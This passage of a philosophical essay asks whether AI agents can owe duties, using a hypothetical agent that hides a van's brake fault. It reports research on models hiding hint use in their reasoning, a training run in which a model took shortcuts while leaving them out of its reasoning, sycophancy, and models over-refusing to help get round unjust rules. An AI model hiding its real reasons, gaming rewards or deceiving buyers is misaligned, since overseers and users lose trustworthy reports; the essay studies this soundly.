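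In a later experiment, psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people all judged harms involving physical contact to be less permissible than other harms, which suggests that psychopaths know more about right and wrong than Blair's results implied. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate knowledge of norms from personal standards. American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits read a set of dilemmas. Some said whether they found each act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with more of these traits differed only in their beliefs about society's norms, the traits should have predicted both kinds of answer equally well. The results suggest that they differ in their personal standards too. The study is informative about psychopathic traits, but few online workers are likely to be psychopaths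 in the clinical sense.

### Knowing the rules and not caring

Semler thinks psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose to act otherwise or lack the motivation to act well. They would then still be moral agents, but bad ones. On this reading, a psychopath who swindles a pensioner violates a duty not to swindle him. A machine that understood the norm against deception but was indifferent to it would also have a duty not to deceive, provided moral reasons could motivate it in at least some situations.

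Alternatively, psychopaths may not understand what makes hurting people different from talking in class. The swindler would still know that there is a rule against fraud and that the police enforce it, but he would see it as no different from a ban on parking. If duties require moral understanding, he would have no moral duty to the pensioner, and other people could only restrain him. A machine that had learned a list of forbidden acts without understanding what they had in common would be in the same position.

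This is hard to believe about the swindler. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola describes psychopaths as good at working out what other people think and feel but poor at sharing the feeling. If that is right, the swindler knows what the pensioner stands to lose and that the pensioner would object, and uses this knowledge to pick his moment. That seems to be enough for him to owe the pensioner honesty. Aaltola, however, concludes that moral agents must be able to share feelings, which would rule out any machine that is not conscious. Semler replies that psychopaths may behave badly for other reasons. They also have wide-ranging problems governing their behaviour rationally, which might make them less responsive to reasons of every kind. In that case a test of understanding would miss the defect, and testers would have to look for it by giving the psychopath different reasons and watching what he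 did.

### Understanding the fabric of moral life

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor ask for much more than the six abilities. In a passage that Semler quotes, they say that moral agents understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life". There is good reason to want this, because norms depend on each other and on ordinary life. Someone who knew only the words of a promise to hold a van for a buyer might not see why it matters that she has already sold her old car or booked a day off work to collect the van.

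Semler replies that most humans would probably fail this standard. People often rely on intuition, find their moral judgments confusing, and hold conflicting views. Even philosophers struggle to develop fully coherent moral views. Wallach and Vallor could answer that they mean practical know-how rather than a theory. A woman who has never thought about the nature of promises can still see from a friend's face that he needs his bicycle back early.

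That answer covers many people but not all. Someone who has just moved to a country with very different manners may misread much of what her neighbours expect of her, but she still has a duty not to cheat them. The demanding standard is better as a description of moral wisdom than as a condition for having duties. Semler keeps one part of it, the idea that understanding involves seeing how reasons and actions connect. A check for Hills's abilities would test this, since an agent that moves correctly from the brakes case to the gas heater case must have seen a connection between them.

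### Correct answers without competence

Researchers who measure moral understanding in language models distinguish performance from competence. A model performs well if it gives morally acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them for the reasons that make them acceptable. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a road-map in *Nature* for testing models on this distinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists the three main problems they identify.

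One problem the road-map identifies is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the road-map, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that models have in effect memorised the usual test questions and the commentary on them. Testers therefore need cases that no model has seen, such as the road-map's example involving artificial insemination and highly unusual family relations.

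Another problem is that whether an act is wrong can depend on many details. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. To check that a model's answers change with the party but not with the day, the road-map recommends changing such details, as in the test of the landlords' repair agents. It also recommends varying the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

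The last problem is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, so there is no single answer key, and a model can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. If a model defends lying to customers in one conversation and condemns it in another, it may be unclear whether it has any single view. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to avoid the need for an answer key by measuring structural conditions of competence instead of comparing models with people. It concludes that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for competence.

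### What the tests have found

Comparing a system's verdicts with people's is the easiest test to run and the most exposed to the facsimile problem. Barabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same 12 scenarios that earlier studies had put to 1,675 Iranian bilinguals. Both models refused to keep the money in a lost wallet or to lie on a CV, as did roughly four in five people. Both also refused to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, which 36% of people were willing to do. But both models chose to divert a trolley with a switch so that one worker died and others lived.

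Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models' choices depend on the context and do not always favour the best outcome. The models also disagreed. For swerving and killing an elderly woman to save a mother and her children, ChatGPT gave a morality rating of 3 out of 7 and Claude gave 6. These findings describe the models' performance. The footbridge is one of the most discussed cases in philosophy, so a model could reproduce the usual answer and justification without working anything out.

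In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Some of the same researchers had already tried a more demanding test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave models and people only twelve cases, and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features of each, connect these with reasons, and argue from them to a conclusion. Blinded human judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's, but the models did worse relative to people when the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail.

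Padding seems to be less of a problem for newer models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that having one model judge another's moral sensitivity would be circular, because testers would first need to know that the judge was sensitive. It proposes checking whether a model picks out the same features after changes that should not matter morally. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that his group ran such a test on 1,000 cases. Distracting material badly confused one very small model but barely affected which features the others identified. However, a model that overlooked the same feature every time would also pass. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy and points out that anyone who reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the noticing.

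A benchmark called MoReBench comes closer to testing the abilities Hills describes, because it scores explanations. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and the best models' analyses scored about 60 to 70%. Lazar and Menghang Zhu suspected that this understated the models' ability, since nobody knew how a person would score. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, and the models' scores rose to as much as 89%. Lazar concludes that developers have solved, or can solve, the problem of getting models to reason well about a single written case. These results are good evidence that models can explain why an act is wrong, but weaker evidence that they can do so in new cases, because MoReBench took its cases from existing datasets and models may have seen some of them.

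May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His disagreement with Lazar is partly about the burden of proof. Lazar takes good reasoning on many cases as a sign of competence, while May wants tests that a system could not pass by using memorised material.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some support to May's caution. It scored the explanations of 13 models on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment up to universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, whatever their size and however the researchers prompted them, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing the reasoning itself. It acknowledges that this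 is an inference from correlations. Still, someone who appeals to a principle where it barely applies, such as a seller who cites human dignity when a buyer asks about a missing cup holder, does not seem to understand that principle well.

A model's performance on clear cases may also not predict its performance on contested ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models agree with people on dilemmas where people agree with each other, but draw on a narrower range of values than people do when people are divided. The leaking brake line is a clear case. It is less clear whether the agent should let the buyer keep believing that someone else is interested in the van after the other buyer has gone quiet.

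### Models and the moral/conventional distinction

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people compared a computer's explanations of why various acts were wrong with explanations written by humans. Some acts were moral transgressions, such as punching a boy in the face, and others were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. People preferred the computer's explanations for both kinds, especially for the moral ones. So a model could write convincingly about both, but this does not show that it could distinguish between them.

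Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the distinction inside 14 fairly small models. In each model, they identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that influence its moral verdicts. They then wrote new pairs of short phrases in which one phrase was better than the other, either morally or in some other way, such as manners, prudence or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. On these pairs, the heads mattered about as much for the other verdicts as for the moral ones. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the rest, and without the word it was 10% smaller.

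The models therefore judge a theft and a rude remark through largely the same process. They can identify which kind of standard applies, but make little use of this information when they judge. After five examples, every model ranked the annotators' category first for 81 to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested further, removing the category information weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11%, and had less effect or none on the other preferences.

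Some psychologists think human moral judgment is just one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct, so sharing machinery is not a failure in itself. But naming the category is easier than passing the teacher test. A model could label hair-pulling as a moral matter and still classify it as acceptable if a teacher permits it.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested the question about authority more directly by asking models to help users get round rules, many of which were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok helped almost as indiscriminately, while Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. The GPT models' refusals resemble the answers Blair got from psychopaths, who also treated nearly every breach as unacceptable. Ignorance may not explain either result, since the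 psychopaths may have wanted to look reformed and developers may have rewarded the models for refusing. Lazar blames the models' training, not their abilities. If he is right, testers should ask a model whether a rule is fair before asking it to help break the rule.

### An octopus and a board game

Some critics think all these tests are irrelevant, because language models do not understand anything and only reproduce patterns in text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people until it can predict them, then begins to impersonate one of them. It can keep up a pleasant chat, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words with circumstances it cannot observe. Bender and Koller conclude, much as Keshet does about grounding,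 that text alone does not teach what words mean. If they are right, the octopus could write that lying about a leaking boat is wrong and still not understand what a leak is or why anyone would mind.

One reply is that the meaning of a word lies in its role in inference. On this view, someone has the concept of a dog if they have mastered enough inferences like the one from "this is a dog" to "this is an animal". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply the idea to language models. The overview gives reasons to doubt that it fits, one being that the patterns in a model may not resemble the inferences that the theory describes. Still, the reply seems stronger for norms than for dogs, because nobody can point to a promise. To understand what a promise is, a person mostly needs to know what follows from one, for example that the buyer may now count on the van, that she can release the seller, and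 that the seller is still bound if somebody else makes a better offer.

There is also evidence that models do more than store sequences of words. Researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed, so the model was using it. The overview cautions that finding information inside a model does not generally show that the model uses it robustly or appropriately. With morality, the structure researchers find may also be a record of how people write. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models represent different kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, as distinct but related. The arrangement seems to reflect the statistics of the training text, and it showed no sign of the main grouping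 that a leading psychological theory predicts. We would expect this from a system that learned about morality by reading. It does not rule out understanding, because people also learn much of their morality from how others talk.

The claim that models merely reproduce patterns is therefore too strong if it means that they have no inner model of anything. The octopus objection still applies to things that nobody has described. The van agent knows the van only through notes, messages and perhaps photographs, so it could miss a danger that none of them mentions or shows. Someone who sells vans by telephone may never see them either, though she has probably driven one. Lazar's group has begun to test how models reason about norms in first-person video, using 190 labelled clips, but it has no human scores for comparison. The octopus objection has much less force when the agent's notes already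 describe the fault in plain English.

### Knowing a norm and breaking it

Lazar separates analytical competence, which includes understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza similarly distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it. Most of the tests described here measure analytical competence. Lazar is increasingly confident that AI systems have it for single cases, but he thinks much work remains before they have practical competence.

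*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that in some of the 13 models it tested, the justification the model gave did not match the act it chose. The study proposes a sharper test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer is not the right one. A model that follows its own reasoning should still choose the right act, while one that has only learned the rhetoric should choose the answer that sounds better.

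Testers could look for the same gap in the van agent. They would let it complete a sale in which it hides the leak, then show the messages and notes to a fresh copy, with the names changed, and ask whether the seller deceived the buyer. If the copy says yes, the system can recognise the norm in the same case where it broke it. To find out whether the original agent recognised the deception at the time, they could read any reasoning it wrote before answering the buyer, though that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

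If the copy condemned the sale, the agent would be in the same position as the swindler who knows that fraud is wrong. It would be further from having the duty if the copy read the whole exchange and saw nothing wrong.

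## Checking whether a system can answer for what it does

If a woman learns that the man who sold her a van knew its brakes were bad, she will probably want her money back. She will also want to ask him why he said nothing, and will think he ought to answer. She wouldn't expect an answer from the van. Owing something to someone seems to involve being open to such questions, so an entity that could never answer them may be unable to owe anyone anything.

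### Reasoning with someone and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes that people take to each other. In the participant attitude, they resent insults, feel grateful for kindness and forgive those who apologise, because they care what the other person meant. In the objective attitude, they see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. Some excuses leave the participant attitude in place. "He didn't see you" shows that the man who trod on your foot meant no harm, but you could still resent him on another occasion. Others, such as "He's only a baby", suggest that resentment was never the right response to that person.

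Strawson remarked that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you may negotiate with him but you cannot reason with him. Many people treat software this way. The buyer might haggle with the van agent for an hour just to find the words that bring the price down. But people also get angry at printers, so their attitudes do not show which entities they can reason with.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a reason to think that duties belong to such relationships. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines a man standing on a woman's foot. If she tells him that it hurts, she gives him a reason to move that anybody who dislikes pain would share. If she demands that he get off, she gives him a different reason, which depends on her authority over what happens to her foot. Darwall argues that her demand makes sense only if the man can recognise this authority and move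 because of it. He concludes that people have moral obligations only if others can hold them accountable.

Darwall's argument requires only that someone with a duty could respond to a demand, not that a demand ever reaches them. A borrower who has moved abroad still owes the money, and a seller owes a buyer the truth even if the buyer would never discover the lie. Semler's example of a girl who punches a classmate suggests another limit on what is required. The classmate can ask why she hit him, and she can answer that he took her ball, so she is open to a demand for reasons even if she is not yet open to full blame.

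### Character, reasons and blame

David Shoemaker, another American philosopher, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility that this example combines. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses his character, as when a salesman hides faults for a bigger commission because he is greedy. He is answerable for the act if it reflects his judgement about what was worth doing, so that others can properly ask why he did it rather than something else. He is accountable for it if others can properly blame him, punish him or demand that he put things right.

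In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker uses this division to explain mixed reactions to people with conditions such as psychopathy and dementia, who may be responsible in one way but not another. Other writers use the terms differently. Véliz, following Watson, describes accountable people as answerable to others, while Floridi and Sanders apply "accountable" to anything that is a source of good or evil.

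Attributability is too weak for owing something. A stable habit of evasion might be attributable to the van agent, but the buyer's claim is to an honest reply, not to a seller with a particular character. Accountability may be too strong, if the girl is a fair guide. Answerability fits Darwall's argument best, because a person who can take up a demand can also say why he did or did not meet it. It has four parts that testers can examine separately:

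- The agent can give reasons for what it did.
- The reasons it gives are the ones that produced the act.
- It can change its conduct in reply to criticism.
- It lasts long enough for someone to ask.

Language-model agents easily meet the requirement to give reasons. The hospital pump that raised a patient's dose could display a log, but these agents can explain any of their messages, reply to objections and try again if an explanation is unclear. This fluency is a problem, because an agent could explain an act just as well without access to what caused it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when researchers biased models' answers, the models generally rationalised those answers without mentioning the bias.

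### Hints that models do not mention

The main test of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones uses hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentions the hint.

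In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

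*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited them to agree with somebody (53.9%).

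These rates depend partly on the method of classification. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it, but some of the gap may be ordinary summarising, since final answers are much shorter than the working. Whatever its cause, the gap matters for answerability because the buyer normally sees only the answer.

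Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that reports harmful hints but usually omits helpful ones gives an unreliable account of what influenced its answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that her professor favours C may look for an argument for C, find a good one and accept it. If she then gives only the argument, she leaves out why she looked for it, but the argument did persuade her. This defence would not help a van agent that evades the question about the brakes because its owner told it to, then explains that it "wanted to keep the message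 short". That explanation leaves out the actual reason it evaded the question.

### A penalty for admitting it

Developers can accidentally make this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

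*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Over the same training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. So the penalty made the model's reasoning less open without making its work more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts continued at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although both findings come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

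A parent who punishes a child each time she admits to something can expect fewer admissions. Google cites a similar result with AI models as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Whether a system can answer for what it does therefore depends partly on its developers, since training may lead a model that could have given its real reasons to stop giving them.

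In future, a model's written reasoning may show less of how it reaches a decision. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. Testers of such a model would have to rely more on observing what it does when they change the details of a case.

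### People make up reasons too

People also misstate their reasons, often without knowing it. In a well-known example reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

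In a Swedish experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

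Nobody can give a complete and accurate account of their motives, so answerability should not require one. A fairer standard is that an agent can usually report the considerations it was openly dealing with. The shoppers had no idea that position could matter. A salesman whose boss has told him to keep quiet about the brakes knows about the order and can choose to tell the buyer about it.

The hint tests fall between these cases. The hint is in the text that the model reads, like the boss's order, but a person might also underestimate how much an expert's opinion had swayed her. The low acknowledgment rates are therefore weaker evidence against models than they first appear. The result from the reward-trained models is stronger evidence, because they had come to exploit the hints regularly and still almost never mentioned doing so.

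### Looking inside

Other research examines whether models can report on their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, add it while the model is working, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials the model names the concept. When the researchers injected the pattern for text in capitals, for example, the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

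These reports are hard to explain as imitation of human talk, because nothing in the text reveals what the researchers have added. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They showed three small models ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first piece of text it produced. On average, the models found the right word in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. The models also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of the trials that had none. The researchers used concepts that had done well in earlier trials, so the scores probably overstate the models' ability.

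Zou and colleagues then found small groups of components that affected whether a model reported a change. Switching these back to their normal state could suppress the report even when other components still carried the location of the change. So a model can have information about its own state and still answer "none". *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides similar evidence. When researchers asked a model with 32 billion parameters whether a concept had been injected into its processing of earlier text, injecting one raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but better prompting greatly improved detection.

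Critics suggest that the models merely register that something is odd, without any further awareness of their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and is not just a direct translation of it into an answer. But the buyer needs the system to know that it kept quiet about the brakes because of the owner's order. Neither side has tested for that kind of knowledge, which is very different from knowing that an unusual concept is present.

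Experiments closer to her question have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour could. But Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

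Testers could adapt these comparisons to the van agent. They would ask the agent why it evaded the question, then give a different model the same messages and notes and ask it to explain the evasion. They would then rerun the case with one consideration removed to see which explanation was right. If the other model's explanation was just as accurate, the agent's own explanation, however sincere it sounded, would be no better than an outside observer's guess.

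### Giving way and learning

Véliz holds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only programme it. That fairly describes a chess program or a spam filter, but a language-model agent often changes its answer when somebody objects, and it may thank them for pointing out the mistake.

A system may change its behaviour too easily when criticised. Young cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. An assistant that gives up a correct answer as readily as a wrong one is not responding to the content of the criticism. To check for this, testers could send the van agent a sound complaint after each of 100 sales in which it hid a brake fault, and a baseless one, such as that the warning spoiled the buyer's morning, after each of 100 sales in which it disclosed the fault.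 Suppose that in its next sale, the agent starts warning buyers after 80 of the sound complaints. If it also stops warning them after 75 of the baseless ones, it is only pleasing whoever complained last. If it stops after only 5, it can distinguish good criticism from bad.

The change also has to outlast the conversation. Using a deployed model does not normally alter it, so the apology has no lasting effect unless the agent writes down what it learned and consults the note later. Relying on a note is good enough, since people do the same. But if the agent apologises, forgets, and behaves well a month later only because the company has retrained it, the buyer's criticism has led people to repair a product. This is an example of what Strawson called the objective attitude.

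### Lasting until Saturday

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat persistence as a requirement for being a person, because people exercise a sense of justice over a whole life. They say that a running copy of a language model that lasts only a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. Having a particular duty requires less persistence than being a person does. A man on his deathbed has a duty not to lie to his daughter, even though nobody will be able to question him about it tomorrow.

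How long an agent must last therefore depends on the duty. If the agent selling the van can owe the buyer honesty at all, it can owe it for the thirty seconds its reply takes. A promise to hold the van until Friday requires something that still exists on Friday to turn other buyers away. The buyer may complain even later, and there must then be something that can answer for the conduct as its own.

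It is not obvious what would answer for a promise that an AI system makes while selling someone's van. The underlying model will probably outlast the sale, but thousands of other copies of it may be selling other people's vans, and a promise by one copy does not seem to commit the rest. A single run of the model may end within seconds. The most plausible candidate is the whole agent, meaning the model together with its notes, its goals and the account it writes from. The agent can continue through many runs, as a person does through nights of sleep.

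A woman who loses her memory still has to return the bicycle she borrowed, once somebody tells her about it. Similarly, gaps in the agent's memory need not prevent it from answering for its promises, if its notes record them and it treats them as its own. But if the company deletes the notes and starts a new agent, the new one is like a clerk who has taken over someone else's job. The clerk can keep the firm's promises and apologise for the firm, but it would be odd to ask him why he made promises that were his predecessor's.

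### Punishing a machine

Holding someone responsible often involves punishment as well as hearing their answer to a complaint. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers blaming the programmers, but they may have warned that the weapon would make its own choices. He also considers the commanding officer, but nobody ordered this attack. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. In his view, punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, and it is hard to see how anything people did to the weapon could do that. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

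This is a version of the responsibility gap, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 2004 paper by Matthias. John Danaher identified a narrower problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When something terrible happens, people want the guilty to suffer. If a robot caused the harm, they may find nobody who deserves to suffer, since the robot is not a fit target for punishment and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to warrant it. Insurance can compensate the victims but does not satisfy the wish for retribution. Danaher worries that people will look for scapegoats or lose faith in the law, although he notes that opponents of retribution might welcome the chance to change people's minds.

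Véliz's claim that punishing robots "would be mere staging" supports Sparrow's premise. People could lock a robot in a cell, she says, but losing freedom punishes only those who value it. She is right about any system that values nothing.

Something that cannot be punished may still have duties. A woman who has never minded losing money, freedom or her reputation might keep her promises because she cares whether people can rely on her. A judge could do nothing to her that she would regard as a punishment. If she borrows a bicycle, she still has to return it, and this duty guides her better than it guides most people. Her case suggests that having duties depends on being open to reasons, and that the threat of punishment is often a substitute for that openness.

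The best counterargument comes from John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to suffer for it, through the law, other people's opinion or her own conscience. The woman seems to meet even this standard, because her conscience would trouble her if she let somebody down. A machine might feel nothing of the kind. On Mill's view, the
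crucial issue is then whether a conscience has to be painful, which depends on whether duties require feeling. If a conscience is only a disposition to recognise one's wrongs and correct them, a machine could have one.

Accountability also includes repair, much of which requires no suffering. An agent can withdraw a false statement, warn the buyer not to drive and cancel the sale. It can also send a refund, though the money will come from its owner. The buyer can therefore get most of what she wants from a complaint, even if Sparrow and Danaher are right that no machine can satisfy the wish for retribution.

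### Standing that people confer

All of these tests assume that whether a system is answerable depends on what it can do. Fenoglio (2026) rejects that assumption in *Asymmetric Communication*, building on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. Having commitments is thus a status within a practice, a bit like being a member of a club, and examining a person's abilities would not reveal that status.

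Fenoglio finds three asymmetries between people and language models: only people decide whether a model's output is correct, only people bear the consequences when somebody acts on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A more capable model would not change this. Even if it reported accurately on its own internal states, those reports would only be reliable readings. On this view, two AI systems that exchange messages no person reads or acts on have not communicated in the relevant sense.

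If Fenoglio is right, the van agent could pass every test described so far and still owe the buyer nothing, because it is not part of a practice in which others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. Only a change in human institutions, not better engineering, could alter this, and Fenoglio leaves open whether that is possible. Such a change might involve an online marketplace letting buyers lodge complaints against an agent itself, requiring the agent to reply, and no longer accepting its promises after it broke one.

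This is partly true, especially of promises and jobs. A hospital gives a nurse her night-shift duties by appointing her. But putting Semler's giraffe in charge of a bank's security gives it no duties, so people can confer duties only on something capable of having them. Some duties also seem to exist without anyone conferring them. A traveller who reaches a village where nobody recognises him as a member of any group still has a duty not to poison the well.

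The claim that people alone bear the consequences also seems to describe present arrangements. Fenoglio calls it structural, meaning that it holds whatever a model can do, and that is true as long as people keep the arrangements as they are. But people have often refused standing to those who deserved it. Courts' refusal to hear the testimony of enslaved people did not show that enslaved people could not give their word. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people gave their word to each other and had standing among themselves. That is a good reply, but it means that a powerful group's refusal does not settle who belongs. The buyer is a person too, and if she challenges the agent and expects an answer, she has begun to treat it as a participant. Whether she is mistaken depends largely on what the agent can do with her challenge.

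### The buyer complains

Suppose the buyer asks about the brakes on Wednesday, and the agent replies that the van "drives well". She collects it on Friday. On Saturday the brakes fail at a roundabout, though nobody is hurt, and she writes to ask why the agent didn't tell her.

The agent will give her a reason. If it says that it knew of no fault, its own notes contradict it. If it says that the owner had told it not to mention the brakes, testers can check by rerunning Wednesday's conversation many times with and without that instruction. If copies of the agent evade her question in 90 of 100 runs with the instruction but only 4 of 100 without it, the agent has given her the real reason, or at least the main one. If they evade it about as often either way, the agent has blamed the owner for something it would have done anyway.

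She might then tell it that no instruction could justify risking her life. An answerable agent could accept this, warn her not to drive the van, and tell the next buyer about a cracked fuel line even if the owner objected. It should also be able to reject an unfair complaint, such as that it should have predicted a puncture. If it apologises as warmly for the puncture as for the brakes, and then hides the cracked fuel line from the next buyer, it is only managing complaints.

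The company may also have shut down the agent she dealt with when the sale went through. A new copy could read the log and tell her about the instruction, as a new employee could, but it could not answer for having followed it. She would have to take her complaint to the owner who gave the instruction and the company that ran the agent.

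## Deciding whether a duty-bearer must be conscious

Suppose an improved van agent passes every test described so far. It warns the buyer about the brakes because they put her in danger, it can explain why hiding the fault would be wrong, and it gives its real reasons when she complains. But it has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be this agent. It therefore also lacks sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think that an agent like this could not owe the buyer anything, however well it treated her.

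### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz adapts the idea to ethics with "moral zombies", which give to charity, insult people and betray their friends just as humans do, but never feel guilt or compassion. She grants that such creatures are conceivable and that they would do good and harm. But hurricanes also do harm without being moral agents, so she asks whether moral zombies are conceivable as moral agents. She argues that they are not, roughly as follows.

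1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which takes understanding what it is to harm someone and caring about it.
2. Only an entity that has felt pain can understand what it is to inflict pain.
3. Only an entity that can feel can care about anything.
4. Moral zombies feel nothing.
5. So moral zombies are not moral agents.

Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, so the conclusion applies to them too. She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot prove it about rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel.

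### Having felt pain

One of Véliz's examples resembles Darwall's. A woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie does so. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been hurt in other ways. People who know roughly what pleasure and pain are like have what Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". Before they act, they imagine the result, flinch at the thought of an injury or smile at the thought of a friend's happiness, and choose accordingly.

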